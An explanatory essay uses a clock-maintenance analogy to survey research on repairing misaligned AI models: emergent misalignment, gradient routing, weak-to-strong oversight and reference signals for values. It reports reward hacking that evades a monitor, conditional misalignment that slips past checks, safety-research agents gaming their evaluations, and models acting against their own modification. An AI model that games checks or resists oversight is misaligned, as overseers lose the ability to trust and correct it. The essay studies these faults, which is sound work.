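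*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Adjusting single features made healthy models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned damaged models to nearly normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

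### Undoing the damage with a few examples

Misalignment caused by bad training data can be surprisingly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 small training steps, or about 120 examples by their count, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

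However, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Health advice mostly stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects, but the original fault partly remained. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behavior hadn't fully returned to normal even after 180 steps.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to be careful with such results. They trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round could make the repaired model go wrong again. The model had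 apparently responded to the length of the answers as well as to the advice in them.

This study mainly covered one model and one kind of advice, so it doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result. But a repair that depends on the length of the examples could fail as soon as somebody trains the model on something else. The OpenAI experiment is worth repeating with answers of equal length.

### Networks with removable parts

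Ordinary training doesn't keep a network's functions apart, but developers can impose some separation. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology. The reserved part was 64 of the layer's 4,096 neurons and one of its 32 attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another. Training then worked as follows:

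1. When the model reads an article labeled as biology, only the reserved part learns from it.
2. For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. The remaining articles train the whole network normally.
4. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero, and most of the biology goes with them.

Labels are never perfect, and an article about medicine may contain plenty of biology. The method tolerates imperfect labels because text about a subject tends to update the part of the network that already stores knowledge of that subject. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. The part of the network they kept learned only as much Spanish from those tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, or about 0.7% of that number.

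The removal was also hard to undo. The researchers had to retrain the model on 92 million tokens of biology before it was as good at the subject as an ordinary model. A model made to forget by a standard method, applied after training, needed only 13 million. The researchers' method took 5–6% more computing. Shilov and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, because they used small models and measured only how well the models predicted text.

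Later work added more compartments. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model of 800 million weights with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the method worked at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Anthropic hasn't used it in its production models, and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

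These methods have to be in place from the start of training, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move knowledge inside an existing model. The model must be a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Developers use hazardous text to train only a chosen group of experts. They train the other experts on general text with the chosen group turned off, and the hazardous knowledge those other experts already had fades. Developers can then remove the chosen group.

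A disposition is harder to isolate than knowledge, but Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolated one kind of cheating in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their 8-billion-weight model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned both its answer and the code that checked the answer, and earned a reward if the check passed. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that passes anything, by deleting the rule against using a number twice, or by quietly solving an easier problem. The researchers' monitor could detect only the first of these.

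Penalizing the cheating that the monitor detected made the model appear to cheat less than it did. The model gave up the first trick and learned the second, which it used on about 26% of attempts. So the researchers stopped penalizing the cheating and added two new sets of neurons, one to keep and one to throw away. Both learned from ordinary attempts, but only the disposable set learned from attempts that the monitor had flagged. The researchers also trained the set they wanted to keep on its own, using other coding problems that offered no way to cheat.

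During training, this model used the first trick on up to 38% of attempts. When the researchers deleted the disposable neurons, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before this training. The other two tricks, which were better hidden, never became common, presumably because the obvious one still earned a full reward.

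Of the methods described here, this method comes closest to the clock's rule of keeping functions separate. But developers have to choose the fault beforehand, and they need a monitor that recognizes at least some of it. A virtue like honesty would also be harder to isolate than the clock's calendar, which has one drive shaft, because a model needs honesty in every answer.

### Rehearsing on a smaller model

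A trial on a small model takes little compute and can go wrong without harming anybody. In June 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues tried to reproduce Betley's effect in the simplest setting they could find. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team succeeded in models with as few as half a billion weights. In a 14-billion-weight model, 40% of answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent.

Turner's team also made the change itself as small as possible. Instead of retraining the model, they left its weights alone and added a correction to a single table of them:

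new weights = old weights + s × (b × a)

Here a is one row of numbers, b is one column, and s sets the strength of the correction. Multiplying b by a produces a whole table. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million weights, but training has to find only 10,000 numbers. A fault that fits into so few numbers is much easier to study than one spread across the whole network.

Small models can also lack a fault that appears in large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two became misaligned both times, and they were the only finished chat models in the group with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, since alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four models it covers, including Qwen models with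 235 and 397 billion weights.

Turner's results seem to contradict this, but Turner's team trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, which are closer to open malice than faulty code is. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by James Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no broad misalignment after training on insecure code, but about 42% after training on medical data. A developer who tested a coding update on that model would have seen no problem and could then have damaged a larger model.

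A repair that works on one model may not work on another. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported on a training method that had worked almost perfectly on a model with 4 billion weights but gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. But in August, Anthropic found that fixes for ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery, still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones used to develop them.

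| What researchers tried on small models | Result on larger models | Did the trial give a good prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Causing broad misalignment with bad advice | GPT-4o became misaligned too | Yes |
| Causing it with insecure code | Small models mostly resisted, and the largest did not | No |
| Anthropic's training method of April 2026 | No significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | No |
| Anthropic's fixes of August 2026 | Worked on models up to 4.7 times larger | Yes |
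| Removable knowledge modules | Worked at every size up to 5 billion weights | Yes, so far |

An engineer can calculate how a change of scale will affect a clock, but nobody has a comparable law for dispositions. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and its misalignment, which means size accounts for only about 45% of the variation between their models. Developers therefore still have to test at full size.

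### Side effects that a check can miss

After a repair, developers test the model on subjects that should not have changed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later found, in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), that a model can pass these tests and still have the fault. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, far more than the OpenAI team had used. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers asked it to write its answers as Python code, which made the questions look more like the insecure code it was trained on, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 0.41%.

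That is a low rate, but testers would have trouble finding it even if they knew what to look for. If misaligned answers come at random, the chance of seeing at least one in n answers is:

1 − (1 − 0.0041)ⁿ

With 50 answers, testers would have a 19% chance of seeing a misaligned one. They would need about 730 answers, all in the right format, to raise that chance to 95%. A service that handled a million such requests would give about 4,100 misaligned answers.

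Mixing good examples with the bad ones made the fault even harder to detect. A model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 25% of the time when it had to answer in Python. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

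The same problem affects one of Betley's original comparisons. GPT-4.1 had seemed unharmed by insecure code that users wanted for teaching. But when Dubiński and colleagues made their questions look like a teacher's request, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time.

These experiments suggest that a check should include questions that resemble the faulty training data. Developers can write such questions if they know which data caused the fault, but with trillions of tokens of training text they often won't know. The methods for inspecting a model's internal activity may then help more than further questions. Wang and colleagues saw their toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared.

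A repair can also damage something that nobody thought to test. In its August study, Anthropic rejected any fix that made the model worse at a fixed list of abilities, and it acknowledges that the accepted fixes may have harmed abilities not on the list. A clock repairer has a similar problem but far fewer things to check, because a new gear can affect only the parts connected to it.

### Going back to an earlier version

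If a repair to an AI model fails, its developers can restore the earlier weights from an exact copy. At the usual two bytes each, the weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap drive. The clock's caretakers lack this advantage, since no foundry could copy the equation-of-time cam as exactly.

Developers can also save copies of a model during a repair and choose the best one afterward. Schreiber and Goldstein saved one about every five steps in a 40-step training run. The models usually learned the task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early kept an average of 93% of the new skill without a measurable side effect. In the worst of seven cases, it kept 75%. But when the researchers used prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, one early-stopped model did about as badly as the fully trained version.

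Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic still retires old models because running them for the public is much more expensive than storing them. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

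Anthropic also promises a report on each retired model. The report includes the company's analysis of how people used the model and an interview in which the model can give its preferences about future models, though the company doesn't promise to act on them. A later researcher could use the reports a little like a maintenance log.

"As long as the company exists" is a modest promise by the clock's standards, since few companies last 200 years. The weights are also useless without software and chips to run them. Nobody can learn much by looking at a saved model, so it is more like a spare part in a box than a stopped clock.

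A restored model is out of date, like a restarted clock whose dials still show the day it stopped. Its knowledge ends when its training did, and it lacks every improvement made since then, including repairs to other faults. If the older version already had the fault, restoring that version won't remove it.

### Behavior documents as manuals

AI companies have begun to publish documents that describe how their models should behave, the nearest thing to a manual for an AI model. Anthropic released the current version of its constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution sets out the values the company wants Claude to have and explains the reasons for them, and Anthropic uses it in training.

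Microsoft published its own draft code of conduct for AI models in September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long, concentrates on keeping people in control, and should guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than break the rules.

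A repairer can use these documents to work out what counts as a fault, which is not always obvious. If a model refuses a request, for example, the document may show whether the developers wanted that. The documents are much less help with the repair itself. Unlike a clock manual, which would explain which part moves which, a constitution can't show which weights make a model flatter its users.

A clock manual can only explain how to make a repair, but developers can use a behavior document to make one, by revising the document and training the model on the new version. People may mistake the document for a description of the model. Microsoft's draft describes models that the company hasn't yet trained, and even a finished constitution records what the developers wanted, which may differ from what training produced.

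### Can a weaker overseer make the repair?

The AI equivalent of maintaining the clock with Bronze Age technology would be people, or weaker AI models, repairing a model more capable than they are.

Researchers study it by letting a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak teacher labels examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model learns from the labels. They then measure how much of the possible improvement the strong model achieved:

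gap recovered = (strong model's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

A result of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if all the labels had been correct.

In Anthropic's April study, the teacher had half a billion weights and the student had 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, which cost about $18,000, and reached 0.97. On problems the copies hadn't worked on, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. That method failed to help Claude Sonnet 4.

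The result shows that a weak teacher can be enough if somebody finds the right way to use it. But the copies of Claude that found the method were far more capable than either the teacher or the student. They also received a score for each attempt, which Anthropic could calculate only because it already knew the right answers. People overseeing a model that knows more than they do won't have those answers.

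The August study came closer to the real situation. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had missed most of its usual safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 repairs in 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap between the early version and a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training.

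The winning repair contained just over 2,000 training examples, made from simple templates or public data. At a minute each, a person could read them all in about 34 hours. The repair is therefore far more transparent than the model it changes, and people could check a weaker model's work before using it.

However, Anthropic measured success with public tests and simulated conversations, which can only approximate how a model behaves in ordinary use. It didn't check whether the repair would survive heavy training on other tasks. Some serious faults may also be too rare or new for anyone to have written a test.

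People did worse than the AI agents in the same study, but under worse conditions. On deception, six experienced safety researchers proposed methods that closed an average of 20% of the gap, compared with 85% for Claude. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing the results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. The comparison shows how much repeated testing helps, but not that people are poor judges of what a model should do.

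### What could play the part of the Sun?

Noon sunlight corrects the time kept by the clock's pendulum, but the clock can't affect the Sun. The Sun is also always an accurate reference for solar noon, because its position defines solar noon. Similarly, developers who want to keep a model's values from drifting over many rounds of training need a reference to correct them by.

The reference has to be out of the model's reach. Unlike clocks, AI models have sometimes acted against their own modification or monitoring. Even agents assigned to improve safety tried to get around their tests. In the April study, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student model to give that answer without using the teacher model. In August, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic concluded from the April study that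 such agents need evaluations they can't tamper with.

The table lists five things that might serve as a reference for values.

| Possible reference | What makes it useful | How it differs from the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| People's judgments | People know a good deal about what they want | A model can flatter or persuade them |
| A behavior document | The text stays the same until somebody edits it | Somebody has to interpret it, and that may be another AI |
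| A fixed set of tests | Every version faces the same questions | A model can recognize the tests or learn only to pass them |
| An earlier model | A later model can't change it if the copy is secure | It may have the same fault |
| Facts and proofs | They don't depend on anyone's opinion | They can't settle what is worth doing |

Facts and proofs come closest to an outside reference that a model can't influence. If a model gives the wrong boiling point for water, someone can find the error with a thermometer and correct it. But facts can show only that a statement is false, and no measurement can show how much a model should value a user's privacy against another person's safety.

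There are further reasons to think values have no equivalent of the Sun to be checked against. Two people from different countries who watch the same sundial will agree on when noon comes, but they may never agree on what a good model should do. Some philosophers think moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, but even if they are right, nobody has an instrument that can detect those truths as a lens catches sunlight. People's values also change over time, and conversations with AI models may be one of the causes. If so, a model checked against people's values could appear correct partly because it had shifted those values toward its own.

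One reply is that Hillis combined two poor references with different weaknesses, so he didn't need a perfect one. Developers could likewise combine human judgments, written principles and tests, and investigate whenever these conflict.

This would help, but the comparison is imperfect. When a cloud blocks the signal, the clock can wait for the next clear noon, whereas a person who misjudges an answer sends the wrong signal, and the model is trained on it. Averaging the judgments of 100 people instead of relying on one makes the random error about ten times smaller, but doesn't correct a mistake they all share. If a model gives a wrong answer that most people find convincing, asking more people will only make the developers more confident in it.

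Developers can at least reduce a model's incentive to deceive the reference they use to correct it. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, penalizing the model for detected cheating taught it a trick that the monitor couldn't detect. When the researchers used the monitor only to select which neurons to train, the model had nothing to gain by deceiving it. The same approach might protect human judges from deception, but it can't correct a judge who is wrong about what the model should do.
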